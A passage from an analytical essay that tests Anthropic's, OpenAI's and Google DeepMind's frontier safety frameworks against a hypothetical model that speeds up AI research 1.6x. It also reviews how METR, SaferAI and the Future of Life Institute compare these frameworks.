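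Anthropic's July 2026 policy goes furthest here. The company must publish a new analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. It must also share complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version left out something important. The 1.6x model might therefore receive more public scrutiny under the 2026 policy than under the 2025 one, even though it no longer crosses a threshold. But because the duty to publish depends on Anthropic's own finding that the risk is significantly higher, the company could easily delay publication without openly breaking the rule.

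### How outside comparisons rate the frameworks

METR compares frameworks by describing the elements they share, without grading them. It found, for example, that all three developers' policies included plans to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties. Applying the example model to each framework confirms that they have become more alike in structure, since by 2025 each had a threshold for AI research and a related security measure. But the model crosses one company's threshold and possibly not another's, a difference that a list of shared elements can't show.

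Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI instead graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance, and drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, which the team noted may be natural for a young field, since other industries have had decades to develop their methods.

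Stelling and colleagues' main criticism is that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell whether it has kept its word. The results for the 1.6x model closely match this criticism. The example gives the model's abilities and its exact effect on progress, which a real developer would never know so precisely, yet the answer is still "unclear" under Google DeepMind's latest framework and only "probably High" under both of OpenAI's.

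The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) sets out each company's thresholds and safeguards side by side. It finds no clear mapping from OpenAI's risk indicators to particular tests or numerical thresholds. For OpenAI, it lists security controls and safeguards against misuse and misalignment at High, and a halt to development at Critical. But for AI research, OpenAI's own table requires only the security controls at High, so a summary of the whole framework can make the AI research requirements look stronger than they are.

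The same comparison describes Google DeepMind's automation level as the ability to do the work of "an AI research team", which is the looser reading of "any team". The example model can't replace one team, so it stays below the level on both readings. But a slightly better model that could replace one small team would reach the level on the Institute's reading and might remain far below it on Google DeepMind's.

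Overall ratings can also hide changes to a single duty. A company could improve its rating by strengthening its weapons rules while its AI research rules stayed the same or weakened. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the April 2026 update overall, but the update did not change the acceleration threshold, so the result for the 1.6x model is as uncertain as before.
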